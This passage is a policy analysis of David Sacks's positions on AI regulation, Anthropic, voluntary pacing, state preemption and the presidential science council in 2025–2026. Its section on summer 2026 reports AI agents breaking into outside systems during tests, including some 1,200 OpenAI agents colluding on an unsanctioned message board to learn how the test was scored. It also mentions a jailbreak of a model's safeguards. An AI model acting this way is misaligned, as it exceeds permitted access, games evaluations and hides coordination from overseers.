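The argument is fairly good for countries with a real choice of supplier, such as the United Arab Emirates, whose chip deal Sacks worked on in 2025. It is much weaker for China. In December 2025, after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there, Sacks told Bloomberg that China was rejecting them because it wanted to make its own. If so, any chips Chinese companies bought would give them computing power now without turning them into lasting customers.

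Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the race with China. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists export controls on chips among the measures that safety advocates, including Anthropic, have supported. Sacks thinks these controls give Washington too much power. On his podcast *All-In* on 27 March 2026, he called it "excessively heavy-handed" to make companies get permission to sell AI chips anywhere in the world (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). Exporting chips may be worth the risk for the sake of market share, but it puts the American lead at risk, and Sacks won't accept a similar risk for the sake of safety.

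### Regulatory capture and Anthropic

On 14 October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that cover them for their own benefit. Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

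The Decoder linked the quarrel to SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to be more open about safety and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it". This fits poorly with Sacks's theory. OpenAI could have absorbed the cost just as easily, so if the law shut out small rivals, OpenAI should have welcomed it too.

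Still, the economics behind his argument are sound. Complying with a rule often has a fixed cost, which a large company can spread over more revenue. A rule that cost every developer $10 million a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a start-up making $50 million, but less than 0.02 percent of Anthropic's, which was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Kahn. If fear of AI leads politicians to pass many such rules, Anthropic could end up with fewer competitors.

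Anthropic's motive is weak evidence of whether a particular rule is good. A safety test costs the same and catches the same faults whether a selfish company or a sincere one proposed it. But motive matters when lawmakers rely on Anthropic's account of the danger, and they should check that account more carefully if the company stands to gain. They should also look for clauses that only Anthropic could easily meet. The same caution applies to Sacks, whose firm has stakes in hundreds of technology companies.

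In March 2026, Sacks conceded that Anthropic might be acting on ideology rather than trying to shut out competitors, MRC Free Speech America reported. If that is true, "regulatory capture" is the wrong term, although the rules could still hurt small companies.

By August Sacks was making the harsher charge again. Gavin Baker, an investor, said on *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks called this "hubristic". An Anthropic spokesperson called the story "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed it. The remark is secondhand and the company denies it, so it is poor evidence of a plan to take over the economy.

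Anthropic's main defense is that it asks for rules that spare small companies. Clark told critics that simple rules with thresholds could protect start-ups and benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder. Amodei wrote in August 2026 that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the start-up in the example would pay nothing under a threshold like that.

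This answers most of the worry about ordinary start-ups, but it doesn't settle the question of competition at the frontier. A new company that wants to catch up with Anthropic may need to spend billions on computing before it earns much. A revenue threshold would spare it, but a threshold based on computing power would not. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal uses computing power. Models above the line would need outside testing for four dangers:

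- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of human control;
- automated research that could make the other three worse.

The government could block a model that failed. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats airplanes, and says the power would need safeguards against political favoritism.

Open-weight models are a bigger difficulty because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and adapt. If the government blocked one, every start-up that built on it would suffer, even if the start-up itself was exempt. Sacks raised a version of this problem in July 2026, when he argued against branding Chinese open models as the product of stolen technology. He said that doing so would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He cited Cursor, which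 makes a coding tool, and the start-up Thinking Machines, both of which had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

A size threshold can't fix that. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks, but this is difficult because developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Sacks summed up the disagreement by saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while his own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

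Kahn compares AI with restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, so regulation doesn't have to end competition. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and AI could have only a handful of leading companies with or without regulation. That makes the details of regulation more important to get right and is a reason to judge each proposal separately.

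In August 2026 Sacks also criticized a looser arrangement, a plan for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers under SEC supervision. Amodei and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman supported the idea, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026).

### Whether developers can slow down on their own

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

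Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had already asked the US government for ways to slow AI if necessary, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

Sacks replied on 13 September that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and should go ahead and slow down. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process to replace product liability. The Next Web's *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) quoted the post.

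Sacks is right that a company can slow down by itself, without an agency's permission. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company in July 2026, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August.

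However, Sacks was telling the companies to agree while opposing the antitrust waiver that would make an agreement legally safe. Without a waiver, if Anthropic and OpenAI promised each other to slow down, a court might see two competitors restricting output, which antitrust law often forbids. A narrow agreement on safety tests could be lawful, but the companies might not know until somebody sued. Amodei therefore says that some useful kinds of coordination need government support.

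Sacks shares some of his suspicion with people who want much more regulation than he does. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Karpf concluded that companies have too much power over the technology, while Sacks would let them decide whether to slow down.

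The biggest objection to AI companies restraining themselves is that rivals may not slow down. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks to give itself time to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

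At that rate, the world gains about one day for every two to three weeks that Anthropic waits. The low figure is plausible because other companies can keep training and Anthropic is continuing smaller research. The exact number deserves little weight because it comes from a model, not a measurement. It also leaves out one of the main benefits Anthropic hopes for, which is that six weeks of better security could make its own next model safer even if the rest of the industry doesn't pause.

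The estimate partly weakens and partly supports Sacks's position. It suggests that one company's voluntary restraint will do little about a danger that comes from the whole industry. It also shows why he fears rules that bind only Americans, since Chinese developers would have no reason to wait. A rule that covered all American companies would probably delay dangerous capabilities more than one company's pause would, but it would also reduce the American lead more.

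Sacks's best reply is that Anthropic and OpenAI are in such a strong position that the frontier would slow if they both did. His own earlier account of the industry makes this doubtful. In August 2025 he praised the hard competition among "5 major American companies" on frontier models, as quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), and noted that they kept leapfrogging one another. In a market like that, two companies that stop for long are likely to lose their place to the other three.

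Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions to slow down. A report summarized by Fudan University similarly concluded that a laboratory slowing down alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. OpenAI's leaders seem to agree. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted companies to accept shared limits and put safeguards in place before each advance.

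These arguments don't establish what law Congress should pass. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice, and expects opponents to keep accusing its supporters of wanting things they don't want until somebody writes a workable plan. The cartel and the DMV that Sacks describes are quite different proposals, and some of the people he criticizes may want neither.

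### The break-ins of summer 2026

The day after his post, Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic," and argued that developers were responsible for making their technology safe. At a Politico event on 16 September, he blamed public alarm on advocacy campaigns and news coverage, calling it a "fear-mongering playbook". He said no new regulation was needed because developers would be liable if something went wrong. Rozen (2026) reported the remarks in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*.

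Much of the coverage that week concerned Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned, warning that people building AI thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Even if someone had planned it for publicity, Coxon could still be right about the danger, or about what former colleagues believed.

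Sacks also had to reckon with a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The testing organization METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI thought it had isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Zvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had shared a message board for months, and that the company discovered it only after the break-in.

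Other companies had similar incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had broken into systems during tests.

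There is a case for Sacks's use of the word "panic". Nobody was hurt, and even Amodei calls the economic damage from the Hugging Face attack minimal. The incidents happened during tests of the agents' hacking skills, and in Anthropic's cases an ordinary human mistake allowed the agents to get out of the test environment. Fixing the test setup would prevent some of these incidents without any new law.

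But the incidents are hard to read as evidence that developers have safety under control. Four of the world's best-funded AI companies failed to keep their own agents inside a test, and OpenAI missed the warning signs for months. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast may be too gloomy, and Amodei runs a company with an interest in the debate. The break-ins have already happened, however, and most of the facts about them come from the companies involved.

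The failures also weaken the case for one remedy Sacks dislikes, an agency that examines only finished models before release. They happened during internal tests, so such an agency could have missed them. Evaluators working inside a company would have had a better chance of noticing the message board. Amodei's first step is aimed at this problem, and Anthropic gave METR as an example of who might do the work. Sacks has questioned METR's independence. It is reasonable to question any evaluator's independence, but doing so here leaves him without an obvious candidate to check the companies' work.

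His preferred remedy is product liability, which lets people sue a company whose defective product has harmed them. It doesn't require a queue for approval or a new agency, and it gives careless developers a reason to improve. But a company normally becomes liable only after the damage is done. An attack that does little harm leads to a small payment, even if it reveals a fault that could later be catastrophic. A disaster could cost more than the company is worth, and the victims might never collect.

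A lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may provide an early test of Sacks's argument that existing law can discipline AI developers. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). If the state wins a large judgment, Sacks will have better evidence for his argument.

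The European Union is relying more on liability as well. The Next Web reports that from 9 December 2026 it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means a victim need not prove that the maker was careless. The EU also imposes duties on developers through its AI Act, so it is adding liability to regulation rather than replacing regulation with it.

### One national standard

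Sacks opposes state AI laws partly for practical reasons. Developers usually offer the same model across the country, and if every state writes its own rules, a small company may need lawyers in all of them. A large state such as California can also set policy for everyone, because few companies will build a separate model for one market. On this view, Congress should set one national standard.

In November 2025 Sacks described the threat from AI as "Orwellian" and not existential, according to Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential*. In the Republican version of this argument, state laws against "algorithmic discrimination" push developers to censor or distort what their models produce. Such a law might be badly written, but this is an objection to its content, and a national law could contain the same clause and apply it everywhere.

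The practical complaint is stronger for some state laws than for others. SB 53 doesn't affect most start-ups, and Amodei describes the New York and Illinois laws that Anthropic supported as transparency laws too. A company covered by all three would have some duplicate paperwork but probably wouldn't need three different models. For example, rules for every business that uses AI to screen job applicants could affect far more small companies and differ more from state to state.

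Critics reply that overriding state AI laws without setting federal rules would leave a gap. If Congress overrode California's SB 53 without replacing it, the state's requirement to report critical safety incidents would disappear. The Senate's near-unanimous vote against a moratorium on state laws suggests that few senators wanted to take that risk.

Sacks points in response to the administration's framework, which would let states keep their general child-protection laws. That is better than a ban on state laws with nothing in their place. But in September 2026 he also said that no new regulation was needed, so it is unclear what his national standard would require. He may mean that Congress should leave developers under existing law and stop the states from adding to it. If so, his critics have described his position fairly, and they disagree with him about whether existing law is enough.

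Sacks's argument relies on lawsuits to keep AI developers careful, but product liability in the United States is mostly state law. A federal statute that preempted every state rule affecting AI could therefore remove some of those lawsuits. Congress could avoid this with a clause that preserves ordinary liability claims, which people who share his view should support.

Amodei has called for a federal transparency standard, and in 2026 Anthropic went further and asked for mandatory testing. Sacks might accept a transparency standard in exchange for an end to most state rules on frontier models, but he would almost certainly oppose mandatory testing if it let an agency hold back a release.

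### What changed between 2025 and 2026

In an August 2025 post, Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The people he called doomers had expected a "rapid take-off", in which one model would improve itself, leave the rest behind and become superintelligent. He pointed out that the leading models performed about equally well and were developing different strengths. New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025) reproduced the post.

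That was good evidence against a runaway winner but weaker evidence about the speed of the whole field, since five companies can improve very quickly and still stay level. A year later Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Sacks had acknowledged that the situation "could change". In the remarks that journalists quoted in September 2026, he spent less time on whether superintelligence was close and more on who should decide not to build it, though he may still think the doomers are wrong.

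Sacks has made at least one exception to his opposition to government permission. In June 2026, he defended the export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models on social media, a day after the administration imposed them. He said that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He wrote that the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem, Tom's Hardware reported. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, this was the first time the administration had ordered a company to restrict access to a model.

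Others disagreed about the flaw, including Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity executive who read the government's report at Anthropic's request. She said Fable had refused to review insecure code for security problems but had agreed to fix it. She called this "the model working as intended" for defense, in comments from The Atlantic reproduced by Willison (2026). She said Anthropic was not paying her.

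Anthropic lost two models to an emergency order that Sacks defended only afterward. The licensing rules he opposes might have given the company more warning, since it would at least have known that a licensing office existed and what it had to submit. Sacks could say that an emergency order about one known fault is different from making every developer ask permission in advance. That distinction is real, and many people who dislike licensing would still want the government to act in an emergency.

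On most other points he has been consistent. He accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025 and again in August 2026, and he kept warning about China after he left the White House. He also kept opposing government control when it put him at odds with Trump. In June 2026 he opposed government ownership stakes in leading AI companies, which Trump had sounded open to, and called a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders a "stupidity tax" (Ma (2026), *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

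## What his views imply for the council's direction

PCAST will probably advise against most new rules for AI developers, partly because Sacks opposes them. Kratsios also wants less regulation, and most of the members Trump chose have run technology companies. The council had apparently published no advice by early December 2026. Its first real test is a report on AI risk that the Super Intelligence Force agreed in October to commission.

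Sacks opposes most new AI rules, though he defended the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models. As co-chair, he helps choose what PCAST studies, but that doesn't mean the council will oppose new rules too. Kratsios can also put questions to the council, the members can object to a draft, and the president may want advice on something else.

Deborah Stine, who worked on the council's staff under President Obama, told *Science* that "PCASTs typically reflect the priorities of the president who appoints them" (quoted in Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist*). If so, Trump's priorities may be a better guide to the council's direction than Sacks's views. The two men usually agree about AI regulation, so both guides would usually lead to the same prediction on that subject. The predictions would differ on government ownership stakes in AI companies, which Trump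 has sounded open to and Sacks opposes.

### The members named in March 2026

The physicist John Martinis is the only university scientist among the 13 members, compared with eight of 15 in Trump's first term. The other seven in that term came from companies, but five of them were heads of research or chief technology officers, according to Taylor of the American Institute of Physics. Taylor found a similar mix under Presidents Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden.

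Industry has always had seats on PCAST, but top executives have now largely replaced industry researchers. A head of research can tell the council whether a proposed safety test would work. A chief executive may know that too, but also has to worry about what the test would cost shareholders.

Trump could change the balance by filling the nine outside seats that are still open. Even if he gave all nine to university scientists, the council would have 10 of them among its 22 outside members, or 45 percent, compared with 53 percent in his first term. In March the White House promised more appointments, but it does not seem to have announced any since, and there is no sign that any of the 13 outside members has left. The White House page about the council, dated 26 October 2026, still describes Trump as having appointed "the first members".

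| Business | Members | Federal decisions that affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD) | Export controls |
| AI models, search and social media | Sergey Brin (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Model testing, liability and competition law |
| Cloud computing and servers | Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (Oracle), Michael Dell (Dell) | Data center permits and government contracts |
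| Venture capital | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz) | Rules for start-ups, AI and crypto |
| Crypto and neurotechnology | Fred Ehrsam (co-founder of Coinbase) | Crypto trading rules and medical device approval |
| Nuclear and fusion power | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) | Reactor licensing and energy funding |
| Farm technology | David Friedberg (formerly of The Climate Corporation) | Agriculture and biotechnology rules |
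| Quantum physics | John Martinis | Research funding |

The headline of Garisto (2026), *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*, is a little harsh. Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard all have technical doctorates from MIT. Brin, Huang and Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering (National Academies, *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026), and Martinis has a Nobel Prize. This council could write a very good report on chips or quantum computing.

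The council has much less expertise in other subjects. Twenty of the 30 members of Biden's council belonged to the National Academies, according to Rock-Torcivia, and 14 were women, compared with two women on Trump's. When Biden announced his members in 2021, his White House emphasized their expertise in fields such as immunology, ecology, social science and cybersecurity. None of Trump's 13 members is known mainly for work on infectious disease or public health, although biosecurity is one of the three subjects of the AI risk report. The council can bring in technical advisers, but the members would have to rely on those advisers' judgment.

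The American Educational Research Association took the appointments as a sign that the council would concentrate on AI and quantum technology rather than the full breadth of science. That seems right, and it would be a reasonable prediction even without knowing anything about Sacks.

### Where the members agree and disagree

Most of the members' companies would gain from lighter regulation and a single national AI law. Rock-Torcivia noted that Google, Meta and Nvidia had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and that Google was fighting several federal competition cases. These members would probably lean toward Sacks's position even with a different co-chair.

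The members' interests diverge on subjects more specific than "less regulation". Huang and Su can sell more chips if the government loosens export controls. Google and Meta develop AI models that compete with Chinese ones, so they have less reason to want Chinese developers to have better chips. Google also designs its own AI chips. If Sacks asked the council to endorse wider chip exports, he could expect strong support from the chip makers and perhaps only polite interest from Brin and Zuckerberg.

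Sacks's preferred remedy for AI accidents, product liability, would divide the council's members too. Someone harmed by an AI agent would normally sue its developer, and seldom the chipmaker, so relying on lawsuits would cost Nvidia and AMD little, while Google and Meta could be sued. Both Google and Meta confirmed in 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. A developer that fears large verdicts may prefer a clear federal safety standard, especially if meeting it limited the developer's liability. The companies Sacks is trying to spare from regulation could then ask for more of it than he wants.

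The two energy companies already need federal permission for much of what they do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied Oklo's first license application in January 2022 because the application lacked information the agency wanted. DeWitte could cite that experience to support Sacks's warnings about slow approvals, or he could equally argue that few towns would accept a reactor that no regulator had inspected.

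Energy may also take up some of the council's time for reasons unrelated to AI rules. The administration wants to quadruple American commercial nuclear power by 2050, Garisto reported, and a company Trump co-owns announced a merger with the fusion developer TAE Technologies in December 2025. A PCAST report calling for faster reactor licensing would therefore be unsurprising, and very weak evidence of Sacks's influence.

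Nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic is on the council, so members may hear Sacks's criticism of Anthropic with nobody from the company there to answer it, unless the council invites an Anthropic researcher to a meeting.

### Kratsios's plans for American science

On 22 July 2026 Kratsios released *Science: A New Golden Age*, a White House report on how the country should pay for and carry out research. The title recalls *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report in which Vannevar Bush argued that the federal government should support basic research, much of it at universities. Kratsios thinks that arrangement needs an overhaul. According to ANI's *White House Science Report* (2026), he recommended:

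- cutting regulations that slow technological progress;
- moving research money toward projects with a high risk of failure and a large possible benefit;
- using AI more widely in science, including in autonomous laboratories, where robots run experiments with little human help;
- building closer partnerships between universities, companies and the government;
- adding practical technical training to science education.

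On the same day, he told lawmakers that overall federal funding for research would fall in 2027. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the government would still put $5 billion into AI for the research it supports. If total funding falls while AI's share rises, funding for other research has to fall by a larger percentage than the total. A laboratory that can use AI heavily may benefit, but one that mainly needs field workers or a new microscope probably will not.

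There is a decent case for the change in how the government picks projects. Reviewers who have to agree on a grant often favor safe proposals, and a few big discoveries can be worth more than many small ones. But nobody can tell in advance which risky ideas will succeed, so the new approach gives more power to whoever chooses. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump’s new science strategy change US research?* (2026) warned that this report and a second White House document could disrupt which scientists and projects the government funds.

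The Federation of American Scientists' *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?* (2026) proposed judging the effort by results that reach the public, such as new cures, products and opportunities in people's communities. This standard would be hard for a strategy built around AI to meet, because even if AI speeds up experiments, new treatments must still be tested on patients and manufactured.

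Kratsios defended his approach in an October interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. He said that researchers would have to change to stay relevant as AI transformed science, and that more public accountability was needed because of how much the government spends on research. Donovan replied that the evidence for a slowdown in science, one of Kratsios's main reasons for reform, was relatively weak and that such arguments were "easily weaponized". PCAST could be asked to settle the dispute, and only one of its 13 members works at a university.

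Kratsios and Sacks hardly disagree about AI regulation. They worked together on the AI Action Plan and the proposal to override state AI laws, and *Science: A New Golden Age* starts from a similar dislike of regulatory barriers. They differ more in focus. Since leaving the White House, Sacks has talked mostly about the race with China, Anthropic and the people he calls doomers. Kratsios has spent much of 2026 on grants, laboratories and training. His interest in practical training fits the theme the White House gave PCAST in March, the effect of new technologies on American workers.

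Kratsios is better placed than Sacks to decide what the council does from week to week. He works in government full-time, has OSTP's staff to draft papers and arrange meetings, and deals with the research agencies as part of his job. His claim to the co-chair's seat is also secure. Sacks has a venture capital firm and a podcast to attend to, and the 130-day limit may still apply to him.

Trump has also appeared in support of Kratsios's agenda. The White House's *President Trump Presents National Medals of Science and National Medals of Technology* (2026) describes him handing out the medals on 8 October at a summit named after the July report. Sacks can still call the president, which may be enough to win an argument over one report, but that access is less useful for running a council that could be working on several subjects at once. Sacks told Fox Business in March that Trump wanted to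 "keep the pedal to the metal on everything tech", but Kratsios's staff will more often write the studies.

### The council's record since March 2026

When its members were announced in March, the council had no date for a first meeting, according to The Quantum Insider's *John Martinis, Nobel Prize–Winning Physicist, Joins White House Science And Technology Panel*. More than eight months later, there is still no obvious public sign of a meeting, a subcommittee or a report.

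The government normally has to announce formal council meetings in advance. It announced an open virtual meeting of Biden's council in the Federal Register's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024), but no similar notice seems to have appeared for 2026. Most likely, the full council has not yet met in public. Subcommittees can work in private, however, so some members may have started work.

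Rock-Torcivia wrote at the end of March that PCAST's first recommendations were due within 90 days, which would have been 23 June counting from the announcement. Executive Order 14177 contains no such deadline, and the council does not seem to have released any recommendations around that date. Either the council missed an informal deadline, or there was no deadline.

*Science: A New Golden Age*, the most ambitious White House science document of the year, appeared four months after the council got its members. Kratsios released it under his own titles, and neither co-chair has drawn much attention to any part PCAST played in writing it. PCAST was created to advise on science policy, so it would have been an obvious place to develop such a plan, or at least to criticize a draft.

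This record is weak evidence against the idea that Sacks is steering PCAST toward deregulation, because the council has done little for him to steer. But it is not evidence that he has tried and failed. He may have been too busy, or found that calling Trump and giving interviews got results faster than organizing a study by 13 executives. The White House said in January 2025 that the council would "spearhead American innovation", but nearly two years later, other parts of the government have done that work.

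### The report on AI risk

On 15 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting, adopted its charter and agreed to commission a report on AI risk from PCAST. It asked for three subjects, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*:

- **Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.** This covers attacks on computer systems, including those that run power grids, water supplies and hospitals.
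- **Biosecurity and dual-use applications.** A dual-use tool can help or harm. A model that helps a scientist design a vaccine, for example, might help someone else make a virus more dangerous.
- **Model control and accountability.** This is about whether developers can keep their models within set limits, and who answers for it when they can't.

The choice of subjects already goes further than Sacks's public comments that autumn, when he called fear of AI a panic. A body that thought the danger was mostly hype would have little reason to ask about control of the models. But asking for a report is also an easy way to respond to public worry without committing to anything.

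The charter started a 120-day period for the task force's work. Counted from 15 October, the period ends on 12 February 2027, about a week and a half later than if it were counted from the day Trump named the leaders. PCAST could deliver its report after that date, but the task force would then have to finish its conclusions without it.

Neither the White House nor the co-chairs appear to have said who is writing the report or how far along it is. By 5 December, 51 of the 120 days had passed. Federal rules normally require at least 15 days' notice of an advisory committee's meeting, so if the members are to approve the report in public before the deadline, a notice should appear by about 28 January.

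A short timetable favors people who have already formed their views. Thirteen busy executives are unlikely to write a long technical report over the winter holidays, so staff or a small subcommittee will probably write the draft, and most members will see it late. OSTP has the staff for this, which gives Kratsios an advantage. Sacks has a different advantage because he sits on the task force and co-chairs PCAST, so he can help decide what the task force asks and then help lead the council's response.

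The task force is also doing related work itself. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, will build a system for AI companies to report problems early, including breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Jay Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord that AI chief executives signed with Trump in September. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court will enforce it. The Next Web reported that Mark Zuckerberg was one of the prominent figures who didn't sign, so at least one PCAST member is outside the accord that the task force is building on.

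Some signs suggest that the task force would welcome cautious advice. It didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited and Stan repeated. Yet that same week, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, its leaders wrote to warn AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Such a warning is hard to enforce without some rule about what companies must report and when.

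The council will need technical evidence, and the Commerce Department's AI testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an obvious source. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November, said that the White House had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to one of its own offices, which raised concerns about the center's independence. The arrangement may simply be a way to share information faster. But if White House staff can influence both the test results and the council that interprets them, PCAST's report will be less useful as a second opinion.

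### What would show that Sacks's views had prevailed

A council report that reflected Sacks's views would probably treat AI risk as something that developers, courts and existing agencies can handle. The table lists recommendations that would fit his arguments and some that would be hard to reconcile with them.

| Subject | Would fit Sacks's views | Would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and infrastructure | Use AI to find and fix weaknesses; share warnings voluntarily | Require a test of hacking ability before release |
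| Biosecurity and dual use | Screen orders for synthetic DNA; punish misuse | License models that could help make a biological weapon |
| Model control and accountability | Rely on product liability; override state AI laws | Require outside audits; let an agency block a model |

The AI Action Plan, which carries Sacks's name, already called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and for more screening of synthetic DNA orders. If PCAST recommends the same things, that would not show whether it is following Sacks or repeating settled policy. The important details will be whether evaluations are mandatory for companies and whether a poor result has consequences.

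A report recommending light-touch regulation would be weak evidence of Sacks's influence, because the council's other members lean the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that the council had a 90 percent chance of opposing mandatory rules if he steered it and an 80 percent chance if he didn't. Someone who started with even odds that he was steering it would move only to about 53 percent after a report against mandatory rules, but would drop to about 33 percent after a report in favor of them. A report recommending mandatory rules would therefore be much more surprising than one opposing them, and stronger evidence about his influence.

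A more telling test would be a question on which Sacks disagrees with other supporters of light regulation. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Sacks criticized a similar plan in August 2026, though many people would consider it light regulation. A standards body run by the largest AI companies could become the cartel he warns about.

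If PCAST recommends such a body with power to discipline its members, Sacks will probably have lost an argument within the council. If it warns against one, perhaps because smaller companies would have to follow standards written by their largest competitors, his influence will be easier to see. He might accept a voluntary group that only publishes advice as a compromise.

His treatment of open-weight models could be another clue. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations listed the security of these models among his priorities for the task force, Daws reported. A recommendation to protect open models from approval rules would fit Sacks's views, though Andreessen and other start-up investors could well want the same thing.

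The report could also lose its sharper recommendations before publication. Thirteen members with different businesses may agree only on general statements, for example that developers should take security seriously and the government should work with industry. Such a report would leave current policy in place, which is mostly what Sacks wants, and he wouldn't have to persuade anyone.
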